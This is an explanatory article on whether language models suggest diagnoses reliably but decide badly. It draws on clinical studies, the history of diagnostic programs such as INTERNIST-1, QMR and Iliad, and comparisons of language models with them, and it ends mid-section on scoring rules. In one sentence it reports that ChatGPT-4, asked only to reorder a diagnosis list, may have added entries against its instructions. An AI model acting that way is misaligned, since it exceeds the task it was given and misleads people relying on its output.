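# Why language models may be reliable at suggesting possibilities yet unreliable at making decisions

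## Listing possibilities and committing to a decision

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to a request. People use them to suggest possibilities, such as what might explain a symptom, a software fault or an odd measurement, and to decide what to do. One view holds that the models suggest possibilities well but make decisions badly, so people should check the two kinds of output differently. Researchers have tested the parts of this view mostly in medicine, where doctors have long separated listing the diseases a patient might have from choosing a treatment.

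### One patient, three outputs

Consider an invented but ordinary patient, a 62-year-old woman who has spent four days in bed with what seemed to be flu. This morning she became short of breath over a few minutes, and it hurts to breathe in. In the emergency department, her pulse is 110, her legs are not swollen, and she has not coughed up blood. A doctor types this into a chatbot and makes three requests.

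The doctor asks what could be causing the patient's symptoms, and the model lists pneumonia, heart failure, asthma, a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways), a collapsed lung, a heart attack, and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung). The doctor asks for the single most likely cause, and the model answers "pneumonia". The doctor then asks what to do, and the model recommends taking a chest X-ray, starting antibiotics, ordering a D-dimer blood test (which measures fragments left by dissolving clots), and keeping the patient overnight.

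The list is useful if it includes the true cause and is short enough to read. Wrong items do little harm. The doctor rules them out in seconds or, at worst, orders a test that comes back negative. Negative tests are common anyway. Creager and colleagues (2026), in the American *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism*, report that under 10% of patients evaluated for an embolism turn out to have one. Leaving out the true cause is much more harmful to the patient. Accuracy figures can hide this because some of the most dangerous causes are rare. Of the 287 breathless emergency patients in *Midregional pro-Adrenomedullin in addition to b-type natriuretic peptides*, 154 had acute heart failure and 8 had a pulmonary embolism. A program that never mentioned embolism would have missed only those 8. Someone can still correct the omission, but only if they think of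 the missing disease themselves.

The single answer is right or wrong, with little in between. "Pneumonia" is a sensible guess, since *Imaging in patients with acute dyspnea* gives it as the diagnosis in about a quarter of breathless emergency patients, ahead of heart failure (18%), COPD flare-ups (15%) and asthma (10%). But the guess affects which tests follow. Creager and colleagues accept as useful the YEARS rule, which helps doctors decide who can skip a CT scan for clots. The D-dimer cut-off is 500 micrograms per litre if the doctor thinks embolism is the most likely diagnosis. It rises to 1,000 if the doctor thinks something else is more likely and finds neither signs of a clot in the leg nor coughed-up blood. Suppose the woman's result is 800. A doctor who has settled on pneumonia skips the scan, while a doctor who has settled on embolism orders it. A mistake can be corrected while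 she is on the ward and someone is willing to look again, but perhaps not after she has gone home.

The right management plan is harder to define than the right diagnosis. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) describes diagnosis as a sorting task that often has one right answer, whereas management may have none, only trade-offs between risky options, including waiting. Its example is a two-centimetre nodule with a high chance of cancer, found by chance in the upper lung of a hospital patient. The same nodule could lead to different plans depending on the circumstances. An immediate biopsy suits a patient who is unlikely to come back, while a scheduled biopsy suits a health system that can organise the follow-up. A patient who dreads the needle might have a PET scan instead, and one with little time left to live might just have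 repeat imaging.

The breathless woman's doctor must decide whether to give her an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing, before anyone has scanned her. Creager and colleagues think this may help if the scan is delayed, the suspected embolism looks serious enough and her risk of bleeding is low. The decision therefore depends on her medical history and the wait for the scanner as well as on the disease, and a mistake could harm her either way. In a small trial from 1960 that Creager and colleagues cite, 35 patients with embolism received either anticoagulants or no such treatment; five of the untreated patients died and none of the treated ones did. But an anticoagulant can also cause a bleed into the brain, which stopping the drug cannot undo. Treating for the wrong disease is dangerous too. According to *Value of arterial blood gas analysis in patients with acute dyspnea*,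 treatment for acute heart failure might be hazardous for someone who has pneumonia or a COPD flare-up instead. Even after confirming a clot in a stable patient, doctors must still decide whether preventing deterioration is worth the immediate risks of bleeding and of the procedure, according to *Patient Selection and Evidence for Intervention in Deep Vein Thrombosis*.

### Listing tasks and deciding tasks

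A listing task produces a set of possibilities for someone to consider. A deciding task produces a single answer or course of action for someone to act on. The distinction depends more on how people use the output than on its format. If a doctor reads only the top line of a ranked list and treats the patient accordingly, the list has served as a decision.

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. A management plan is the set of tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up that doctors choose for the patient. According to a definition quoted in *Management reasoning scripts*, doctors making such a plan consider the patient's preferences, the circumstances and the allocation of limited resources as well as the medical facts.

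Diagnosis and management can each involve either listing possibilities or deciding on one. A doctor can ask a model for a list of treatment options for a confirmed clot, or for one final diagnosis. A study that compares differential diagnoses with management plans therefore changes both whether the model has to commit to an answer and whether the question is about diagnosis or management. If the plans score badly, either change could be the reason.

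In the 1950s the psychologist J. P. Guilford drew a similar distinction between divergent thinking, which produces many candidate ideas from one starting point, and convergent thinking, which arrives at the single best answer. The match is loose because convergent thinking presupposes that a best answer exists, as in a multiple-choice test, and the lung nodule case has four defensible ones. Guilford was also describing people, so his distinction alone gives no reason to expect that a program good at one kind of task will be poor at the other.

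The same language model can produce the list, the single answer and the plan because it produces all text in the same way. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the basic step: given the words so far, the model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary as the next one. The program picks a word using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. (In practice the units are tokens, which are often fragments of words.) The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps,

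$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the doctor's request together with the facts of the case. The model's parameters, numbers that developers adjust during training on very large collections of text, fix these probabilities. A request for possible causes makes the names of diseases more probable; a request for a plan makes drugs, doses and tests more probable. Nobody has to install a separate diagnosing part and deciding part. Equally, a plan can come out as fluent as a list whether or not it is any good.

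People have drawn opposite conclusions from this mechanism. Goh and colleagues suggest that models diagnose well because predicting the next token resembles the way doctors match a patient to remembered patterns of illness, and they find it surprising that a model should help with management, which depends heavily on the individual and the setting. Marc Succi, a physician at Mass General Brigham in Boston, blames the same mechanism for poor differential diagnoses. He told Healthcare Innovation, in *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis*, that when a patient arrives short of breath, the doctor has only limited, uncertain information, whereas a pattern predictor needs as much as it can get. Because people have used the same premise to argue both ways, we probably can't use it to determine which kind of task a model does better, and we have to measure that instead.

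### Three claims

The view that language models suggest well and decide badly contains three claims: models are good at listing possibilities, they are worse at deciding than at listing, and people should oversee the two kinds of output differently.

*Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* is one source of evidence that language models can list possibilities reliably. GPT-4, a model from 2023, listed ten diagnoses for each of 392 published cases. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 86.7% of cases and in first place in 54.6%. GPT-4 and two other models together produced 11,698 diagnoses, of which 10,875 were incorrect. That proportion is acceptable in lists of possibilities, since even a perfect list of ten usually has nine wrong items, but it would be unacceptable in a set of prescriptions.

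In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models step by step on 29 written cases. The models did worst on the differential diagnosis, where often more than 80% of their answers were not fully correct, and best on the final diagnosis, with management in between. Taken at face value, this contradicts both the claim that models are reliable at suggesting possibilities and the claim that they are unreliable at making decisions. But the marking was strict, because a model got credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A list with one extra disease counted as a failure.

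Recent tests that go beyond diagnosis give more support to the claim that models are unreliable at making decisions. In *ClinEnv* (2026), a simulation in which models work through hospital cases in stages, the models scored 0.40 out of 1 at recovering the discharge diagnoses and 0.13 on the management stages. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reached the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of 333 tasks, but it also asked all the necessary questions and completed all the required actions in only 29.4%. The KlinikeBench gap should be interpreted cautiously, because the model was already committing to a decision when it named a diagnosis, and it did that very well. Meeting every requirement is also bound to be rarer than meeting one.

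A model may well be worse at making decisions than at listing possibilities and still decide about as well as the person who would otherwise decide. Goh and colleagues gave five management cases to 92 physicians. Physicians with their usual resources scored 35.7 out of 100 on average, those who also had GPT-4 scored 43.0, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7. The difference between GPT-4 alone and the physicians without it could be due to chance (P = 0.07).

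A good diagnosis also does not guarantee a good management plan. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), an evaluation of the commercial product Doctorina, found only a weak association between diagnosis and management scores. In some cases Doctorina gave the correct main diagnosis but substandard management, and in others its diagnosis did not match the reference but graders rated its management good or excellent.

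Suppose, even so, that the listing claim and the deciding claim are both true. The oversight claim still does not follow. Let $e$ be the share of outputs that contain a harmful error, $c$ the share of those errors that a human reviewer catches, and $h$ the harm from an error that gets through. The harm that remains after review is, on average,

$$e \times (1-c) \times h$$

per output. The listing and deciding claims concern $e$ alone. Some made-up numbers show how much that leaves open. Say that 10 lists in 100 leave out the disease the patient has, and 30 plans in 100 contain a harmful mistake. The reviewer spots 24 of the 30 bad plans, because a wrong dose is there on the page to see. The same reviewer spots only 2 of the 10 bad lists, because nothing on the page marks the place where the missing disease should be. After review, 8 bad lists remain and 6 bad plans. The model was three times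 as error-prone at planning, and yet more errors now get through in the lists. If reviewers instead wave confident plans through and catch only 6 of the 30, then 24 bad plans remain and the order flips back. To choose between these cases one needs facts about reviewers, and then facts about $h$: what a missed clot costs compared with a needless anticoagulant, and whether anyone can put it right afterwards.

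Even if a model were no worse at deciding than at listing possibilities, and made as many errors in its plans as in its lists, there could still be good reason to check the plans more carefully, because a bad plan may reach the patient within minutes, while a doctor reviews a bad list first.

American regulators already separate lists from decisions, partly for reasons like these. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program that gives doctors a list of options, ranked or unranked, can be exempt from regulation as a device if it meets the other legal criteria, while one that issues a specific output or directive does not qualify. The distinction is less strict than it was in the 2022 version, which contrasted a single selected output with "a list of options". FDA Law Blog's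 *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that the 2026 version drops this wording and instead promises leeway where only one option is clinically appropriate. Software for urgent decisions gets no exemption, however accurate it is, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A program that advised on the breathless woman would probably fall under this rule.

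### Why the evidence comes mainly from medicine

Researchers have evaluated programs that list diagnoses since the 1980s. Medicine also has many written cases with a final diagnosis, so an examiner can check a list against a known answer, and doctors can sit the same test for comparison. However, Goh and colleagues note that the study of diagnostic reasoning goes back a century, while the study of management reasoning is comparatively recent. There is therefore less evidence about management plans, and more room to dispute how to mark them.

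Research, programming and mathematics are useful to compare because $c$ and $h$ differ between them. A scientist can ask a model for hypotheses or ask it which experiment to run, and a bad choice of experiment usually wastes months and money. A programmer can ask what might be causing a fault or let the model change the code. Automatic tests reject many bad changes within minutes, and the programmer can normally restore the old version, though not always the data that the bad version deleted. In mathematics, a model can propose many approaches to a theorem or commit to one proof. If the proof is in a formal language, software can check whether each step follows, so a mathematician can use the model even if nine in ten of its proofs are wrong.

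## What four decades of diagnostic programs showed

Doctors had software for listing diagnoses long before they had language models. These programs, called diagnostic decision support systems, turn the findings a user enters into a ranked list of diseases. Their developers wrote in the medical knowledge by hand, disease by disease, so anyone can trace how a list was produced. One of the earliest, INTERNIST-1, also had an explicit rule for when to stop listing and commit to a diagnosis, which allows a rough comparison between its lists and its decisions.

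### How INTERNIST-1 reached a diagnosis

Jack Myers of the University of Pittsburgh was known as the physician whom other good clinicians consulted when they could not diagnose a case. In the early 1970s, he and the computer scientist Harry Pople set out to build a program that had some of his skill. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes the program, which covered over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings (symptoms, physical signs, test results and facts such as age).

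INTERNIST-1 stored each disease as a profile listing the findings that can occur with it. Each finding on a profile had an evoking strength, from 0 to 5, which represented how strongly it suggests the disease, and a frequency, from 1 to 5, which represented how many patients with the disease have it. Every finding also had an import, from 1 to 5, which represented how important it is to explain that finding in any patient. Myers and his colleagues read the literature and then set the numbers by judgement, because nobody had measured most of them.

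The user typed in which findings the patient had and which were absent. The program collected every disease that could explain at least one of the findings present, then scored each disease $d$:

$$\text{score}(d)=\sum_{\text{explained}}E\;+\;B\;-\sum_{\text{expected but absent}}F\;-\sum_{\text{unexplained}}I$$

Here $E$, $F$ and $I$ are points for evoking strength, frequency and import. Evoking strengths of 0 to 5 add 1, 4, 10, 20, 40 and 80 points respectively. The program subtracts 1 to 30 points for an expected finding that the patient lacks, and 2 to 40 for an unexplained finding. $B$ is a bonus for diseases linked to one that the program has already diagnosed.

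Under the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, an invented patient's jaundice (4 points), red palms (4), spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin (10) and fever (1) add up to 19. The score drops by 15 because the patient has no history of chronic alcoholism, which most people with the disease have. It drops by another 10, to −6, because the patient has a swollen joint, a finding of medium import that the disease does not explain. If a liver biopsy then shows Mallory bodies, which are clumps of protein inside the liver cells, the score rises by 20 to 14.

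Sorting the diseases by score gives a list that mixes rival explanations with unrelated problems. The program separated them with a single rule. Two diseases compete if together they explain no more of the patient's symptoms than one of them explains alone. Suppose a patient has a cough, a fever and unusual thirst. Pneumonia explains the cough and the fever, and asthma explains only the cough, so they compete. Diabetes explains the thirst, which pneumonia and asthma do not, so the patient may well have diabetes as well as one of the other two.

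INTERNIST-1 settled on a diagnosis when the top disease had no competitors left or led the nearest one by at least 90 points, slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that by itself proves a disease. With a smaller lead, the program asked for more information, first from the patient's history, then from examination and laboratory tests. If the lead was 46 to 89 points, it asked questions to confirm the top disease. If the top five or more diseases were within 45 points of each other, it asked questions to eliminate some of them. When it ran out of useful questions, it printed the competing diseases in order, with a note that it could not choose between them.

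Miller and his co-authors tested the program on 19 difficult cases from 1969 that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published. The patients had 43 major diagnoses in total. The program's diagnoses were compared with those the journal had printed from the hospital's own clinicians and from an expert discussant, who worked from the same written findings as the program. In the table, a tentative diagnosis is the top item of a list that the program or doctor left unresolved.

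| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm diagnosis, correct | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Firm diagnosis, wrong | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Tentative diagnosis, correct | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Tentative diagnosis, wrong | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Diagnoses missed, out of 43 | 18 | 15 | 8 |

When INTERNIST-1 committed to a diagnosis, it was right 17 times out of 22, or 77%. The clinicians' firm diagnoses were right 74% of the time and the discussants' 73%, which is effectively the same with so few cases. The program did worse overall because it committed less often and missed more diagnoses. Its accuracy when it did commit is some evidence against the idea that software can suggest but can't decide, although deciding here meant naming a disease, not choosing a treatment. The test also favored the program, because the team had looked at 42 cases and kept only the 19 whose major diagnoses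 were all in the program's files.

Once INTERNIST-1 had settled on a disease, it set aside every finding on that disease's profile, and no later evidence could reverse the conclusion. In one case it diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance that comes with liver failure, and treated the patient's low potassium as a result. But low potassium helps cause the disturbance, so it needed a separate explanation, and the program never searched for one. Miller and colleagues counted six errors of this type, more than any other type, and judged the program too unreliable for clinical use.

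Its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), kept the disease profiles and ran on an office computer. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, describes it as a toolkit. A doctor could look up which diseases resemble gout, enter a suspected diagnosis and see which findings fit it, or enter a few findings and get a list of possible diagnoses. Entering fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and mild anaemia produced a ranked list of 135, with a bacterial infection of the heart lining at the top.

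### Programs that calculated probabilities

INTERNIST-1's points mean nothing outside the program. A score of 14 doesn't tell a doctor how likely the disease is. Iliad, which Homer Warner's department at the University of Utah developed in the 1980s, gave probabilities instead. According to Warner (1992), in *The Iliad Program*, it needed three statistics: how common the disease is among the patients of that clinic or hospital, how often people with the disease have a given finding, and how often people without it do. It combined them by Bayes' theorem. For a disease $D$ and findings $f_1,\dots,f_n$ that the patient has,

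$$\frac{P(D\mid f_1,\dots,f_n)}{P(\text{not }D\mid f_1,\dots,f_n)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(f_i\mid D)}{P(f_i\mid \text{not }D)}.$$

In *Clustered knowledge representation*, Yu, Haug and colleagues report that about 6.2% of their hospital patients had chronic bronchitis. Of the patients with the disease, 38% reported a history of it, compared with 3% of the others. Reporting such a history multiplies the odds of having the disease by almost 13, which raises the probability from 6.2% to 46%. Signs of emphysema or COPD on the chest X-ray, present in 59% of patients with chronic bronchitis and 6% of those without, raise the probability further, to 89%.

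The second step is valid only if, among people with the disease and among people without it, those who have one finding are no more likely to have the other. But findings often occur together. Someone who coughs every morning probably also coughs in winter, and a program that counts both as separate evidence becomes overconfident. Yu and colleagues checked this on 517 patients at a hospital in Salt Lake City. The simple version of Iliad was overconfident for all four lung diseases they examined. Its probabilities were too high for likely diseases and too low for unlikely ones, so its calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right, was poor.

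To reduce the overconfidence, the developers grouped related findings into clusters that each counted once. This worked at the first attempt for pneumonia and pulmonary embolism but made things worse for asthma. The developers had written a condition that could never be true, which made every patient appear to have at least suspected airway obstruction. After a second round of corrections, the overconfidence was no longer statistically detectable for any of the four diseases. But the team had taken its statistics from the same patients it tested on, so a clinic with different patients could expect less accurate probabilities.

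Iliad also advised on what to do next by calculating which of over 6,000 questions, examination findings and laboratory tests would provide the most information for the least cost. In Warner's example, a 33-year-old woman had been short of breath for years. After a few questions and a physical examination, Iliad put the probability of alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, an inherited condition that damages the lungs, above 95% and proposed a $40 blood test to confirm it. Choosing a test is part of management, so even a program best known for its lists made some decisions.

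### How good the lists were

The broadest comparison of the period appeared in 1994. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 hard cases from real patients and listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable for each. Researchers then entered the cases into Iliad, QMR, Meditel and DXplain, a program from Massachusetts General Hospital. Each program's list included the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. The experts considered only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on a typical list relevant, and on average each program suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses the experts had listed.

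Yet each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but accepted as relevant. That is a respectable result for a listing task, since the experts were specialists who had written the cases. It doesn't show that the additions helped anyone, because the experts judged whether a diagnosis was worth considering, not whether it was correct.

How far down the list a doctor had to read to find the correct diagnosis varied widely. At Foothills Hospital in Calgary, two physicians entered into QMR what was known at admission about 154 patients with undiagnosed illnesses. The correct diagnosis was among the first five in 40% of cases for one physician and 36% for the other. It was somewhere on the list in 65% of cases, but some lists had over 150 entries. For a 42-year-old woman with nausea, fever and lower abdominal pain, QMR listed over 200 diseases. She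 had an abscess in the region of a fallopian tube and ovary, which was number 156, further down than a doctor would be likely to read. In an earlier test on 27 published cases, with all the final test results entered, QMR had put the correct diagnosis in the first five 93% of the time. Much of the difference is probably because the Calgary physicians used QMR earlier, when it had less information, which is also when a list is most useful.

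Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, reviewed 36 articles on 11 programs that list possible diagnoses. On average, the correct diagnosis appeared on 70% of the lists, but results differed widely, and chance did not explain 97% of the variation between studies. The lists also varied in length. The researchers avoid the word "accuracy" because a program can raise its score simply by listing more diagnoses. The programs did no better than clinicians at finding the correct diagnosis, and they gave minimal benefit in complex cases, where doctors would most want help.

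### What doctors did with the lists

A program that misses many diagnoses can still help if it supplies the ones its user has missed. *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) tested this with 216 people at three American medical centres, split equally between faculty physicians, residents (doctors in specialist training) and final-year medical students. Each person worked through nine of 36 difficult cases. For each case, they wrote an ordered list of diagnoses, consulted either QMR or Iliad, and then wrote the list again.

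The correct diagnosis was on their lists in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% after it. This net gain of about six percentage points came from participants adding the correct diagnosis in 12.0% of cases and dropping it in 6.0%. They added it in about one in five of the cases where they had initially missed it, and dropped it in about one in seven of the cases where they had initially listed it.

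So a list of suggestions can do harm even though neither program instructs its user to cross out a diagnosis. Wrong suggestions can displace a right one, particularly if the user has room for only a few. It is hard to say how much of this the software caused, because every participant saw every case first without the program and then with it, and Friedman and colleagues had no group that took a second look without the program. Some participants would have changed their minds anyway. The effect was larger for students than for residents and faculty, and larger with QMR than with Iliad.

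Including the correct diagnosis in a list seems to matter more than keeping irrelevant ones out. In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs, 1999), 108 physicians used QMR on written cases, some of which were chosen because QMR could produce good information on them. The physicians did better on those cases, and they were more likely to pick the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it, even among irrelevant suggestions. All the physicians used QMR, so we can't tell from this study how many would have found the correct diagnosis without it. Riches and colleagues pooled five studies that compared doctors' lists before and after they consulted a diagnostic program, and found small improvements, in line with the Friedman result.

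### The argument against the oracle

By 1990 two of QMR's developers, Miller and Masarie, had given up on the "Greek oracle" model behind its predecessor, in which the doctor hands over the whole case, waits, and receives the answer. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), they argued that few doctors wanted diagnostic programs because this model was over-ambitious about what a program should do.

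Part of the objection was the time a consultation took. Miller recalls that INTERNIST-1 needed 60 to 90 minutes, most of it spent translating the patient's findings into the program's vocabulary and watching it work. Hardly any clinician facing a hard case needs help with the whole diagnosis. Usually the doctor needs help with only one question, such as which test would best confirm a suspicion of lupus, but had to sit through the full consultation to get an answer. Miller also argues that diagnosis goes beyond naming the disease and includes drawing out the patient's story over days or weeks, learning how the illness has affected their life, and sometimes trying a treatment to see what happens. Someone has to do all that before there are any findings to enter, and that person already has information about the patient that the program lacks.

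Miller and Masarie defend the doctor's control over the inquiry, which includes deciding what to ask the program, when to ask it, and what to ignore. None of their reasons depends on the program being worse at choosing a diagnosis than at listing several. An hour of typing, for example, is as much of a burden whether the program returns 135 possibilities or one answer. Their argument therefore differs from the view that software should suggest and people should decide.

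The new design did not win doctors over either. Miller (1994) wrote in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, though many simpler ones had become common. When the QMR team taught at medical meetings, it found that even very capable physicians could not use the program productively after an hour's lecture and demonstration. They needed to sit down and use it with an experienced user. Miller suspects that QMR's sales later faltered because buyers did not get that training. In southern Utah, eight family practitioners and other primary care physicians tried Iliad for a few weeks, and most found data entry too slow for a busy practice.

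### Programs that recommended treatment

The history so far suggests that programs can jog a doctor's memory but should leave the decision to the doctor, although programs that recommended treatment complicate that conclusion.

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise on infections and which antibiotics to give. *Analysis of a Multilevel Diagnosis Decision Support System and Its Implications* describes it as the first prominent computer-based consultation system in medicine. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues reported a test in which eight outside specialists judged prescriptions for ten cases of meningitis without knowing which came from the program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty specialists. Ten cases are very few, but on this evidence the program's treatment decisions were at least as good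 as the experts'. This was a stronger result than any of the list-making programs achieved, but Stanford never put MYCIN into routine use.

Later reviews support this. Amit Garg and colleagues (2005), cited by Riches and colleagues, counted how often different kinds of software improved what practitioners did. Diagnostic systems did so in 4 of 10 trials. Reminder systems, which prompt a doctor to give a vaccination or order a screening test, did so in 16 of 21, and systems for prescribing and dosing drugs in 19 of 29. Programs that recommended an action thus improved practice more often than programs that listed possibilities, although few trials showed better outcomes for patients. Janice Kwan and colleagues (2020) pooled 122 trials, largely of alerts and prompts inside electronic records, and found that the software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage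 points on average.

The comparison is uneven because the tasks differ in more than the form of the output. A vaccination reminder applies a rule that a committee has already agreed on, such as offering a flu vaccine to anyone over 65 who has not had one this year. The people who wrote the rule made the hard decisions. INTERNIST-1 had no such rule to follow and had to find one or more diseases among 500. MYCIN was somewhere in between, since it had to make real choices but only within infectious disease. The breadth of a program's task may therefore predict its success better than whether it lists possibilities or makes decisions.

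The broad programs also stuck to diagnosis because diagnostic knowledge was easier to keep up to date. Miller estimates that knowledge about the best treatments for a condition goes out of date within a few years, as new drugs arrive, while the findings that an untreated disease causes change little for decades or longer. His team had to change only 1% to 3% of a typical disease profile per year. Updating a list of the best therapies for all of internal medicine would have taken far more work. A language model has a milder form of this problem, because it learns from texts written over many years and can suggest a treatment that doctors have since abandoned.

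IBM tried to cover a wide range of treatment decisions with Watson for Oncology, which doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center helped to train. It used a patient's record to sort cancer treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) compared its output with the choices of a panel of cancer doctors at a hospital in Bangalore. For 93% of 638 breast cancers, Watson had either recommended the panel's choice or marked it as worth considering. In the same year, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported in STAT that the trainers had relied on a small number of invented patients, and that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one example, Watson recommended that a patient who was already bleeding receive a drug that can cause severe bleeding.

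Both reports can be true. Agreement with one hospital's doctors is weak evidence of how a program handles rare combinations of facts, where a recommendation is most likely to do harm. Counting a match with any treatment worth considering is also generous, because it tests whether the program can make a shortlist rather than a decision. Watson's record shows that a decision program can score well on average and still produce recommendations that no doctor should follow.

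### The old programs against language models

Several teams have since given the same cases to the old programs and to language models. They compared only the lists of diagnoses and did not test treatment decisions, so their results only help show how well language models suggest diagnoses.

*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, using the versions available in early 2024. The test cases were the 36 from the Friedman trial. Nobody appears to have published them, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. DXplain, which now covers over 2,680 diseases, can't read a case as written, so six doctors marked the findings in each description, and two members of the DXplain team, who did not know the diagnoses, translated them into its vocabulary. The language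 models received the descriptions as plain text, with a request for at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood.

| Correct diagnosis on the list | DXplain | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 25, without laboratory results | 56% | 42% | 39% |
| First 25, with laboratory results | 72% | 64% | 58% |
| First 5, with laboratory results | 39% | 36% | 22% |

DXplain did better on most measures, but with 36 cases none of the differences was statistically significant. The laboratory that develops DXplain ran the comparison, and stronger models have since replaced both of the language models it tested. The systems missed different cases, and that finding may last longer. DXplain found the diagnosis in 27 of the 36 cases with at least one way of entering the case, and one or both of the language models found it in six of the remaining nine, bringing the combined total to 33.

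DXplain's developers could find and fix the causes of some of its misses. In a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, the patient had been in pain for three weeks, and DXplain's files counted pain of that duration too heavily against the diagnosis. In a case of cryoglobulinaemia, a disorder of abnormal blood proteins, the disease's profile lacked one of the patient's findings. When findings were vague, the program favoured common diseases over rare ones, which is usually sensible but was wrong here. Feldman and colleagues could not explain the language models' misses in this way.

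Translating each case also introduces human judgement before the program starts. When three doctors independently marked which findings were relevant to the diagnosis, all three agreed on only about 20% of the findings that any of them had marked. About half were marked by only one doctor. A language model avoids this step because it reads everything, but its results depend on how someone phrases the request. Feldman's team cites another researcher, Rutledge, who gave ChatGPT-4 the same 36 cases and found the correct diagnosis among its first six suggestions in 61% of them, compared with 36% for the first five in the table. One extra suggestion is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and a different prompt or model version may have mattered more.

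Language models have done better than older diagnostic programs on rare diseases. *Large language models rewrite the diagnostic rheumatology playbook* (Benavent, Roig-Kim and colleagues, 2025) discusses a comparison by Kremer and colleagues, who tested four language models and three older programs on 60 vignettes (written patient cases) of rare rheumatic disease. The language models gave the exact diagnosis in 35% of cases and the older programs in 8.9%. The language models took about 20 seconds to give a result, while the older programs took over three minutes. This speed removes much of Miller's practical complaint about consulting an oracle. All but ten of the vignettes had appeared in print, so the models may have seen some of them before. Carefully written vignettes also lack the confusion and contradictions of real records.

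Isabel is a more modern program, from a company founded in 1999. It searches a library of medical texts and ranks diseases by how often the patient's symptoms appear with them. *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* (Bridges, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ChatGPT-4 on 201 cases, including the 36 from the Friedman trial. ChatGPT-4 placed the correct diagnosis in the first ten slightly more often (68.7% of cases against 65.0%), while Isabel had it somewhere on the list more often (175 cases against 164). The language model was therefore slightly better at ranking and Isabel at coverage, the reverse of what one would expect if language models were better at listing possibilities than at choosing among them.

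Bridges and colleagues then gave Isabel's lists to ChatGPT-4 and asked it to improve their order without adding anything. The correct diagnosis was now in the first ten in 72.0% of cases, and somewhere on the list in 186 cases. The second number should not have risen, since reordering a list can't add a diagnosis to it. Presumably the model added some against its instructions, or the markers accepted near matches they had rejected before. Either way, part of the improvement may not come from better ranking.

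Isabel returns the same list whenever a doctor enters the same findings, but ChatGPT-4's list changed between runs. Over five runs with the same findings, the share of cases with the correct diagnosis in the first ten stayed between 69% and 72%, while its rank in individual cases varied a lot. In the second run, the correct diagnosis ranked higher than before in 64 cases, lower in 58 and the same in only 79, and in some cases it moved by more than 45 places. A doctor who asks once sees only one of these rankings and can't tell how much the others would differ.

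## How lists, single answers and plans are scored

ChatGPT-4 beat Isabel when researchers counted correct diagnoses among the first ten entries, but Isabel beat ChatGPT-4 when they counted correct diagnoses anywhere on the same lists, so the ranking depended on the scoring rule. Comparisons between listing and deciding are more exposed to this problem because researchers often score lists and decisions by different rules, which can account for part of any gap between the two.

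### Six scores for one list

Suppose the breathless woman turns out to have a pulmonary embolism. Her doctors write an answer key of four diagnoses that were worth considering when she arrived: pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, heart failure and a collapsed lung. A model lists pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, heart failure, asthma and COPD, in that order. Three of its five diagnoses are on the key, and the correct diagnosis is ranked second.

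Top-$k$ accuracy depends only on the final diagnosis. It is the share of cases in which that diagnosis is among the first $k$ entries, so top-1 accuracy is the share in which it comes first. Over $N$ cases,

$$\text{top-}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d_i\in L_i^{(k)}\big],$$

where $d_i$ is the final diagnosis in case $i$, $L_i^{(k)}$ is the first $k$ entries of the model's list, and the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

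Other scores compare the whole list $L$ with the whole key $K$. Recall is the share of the key that the model listed, precision is the share of the list that is on the key, and F1 combines them in a kind of average that is high only when both are high:

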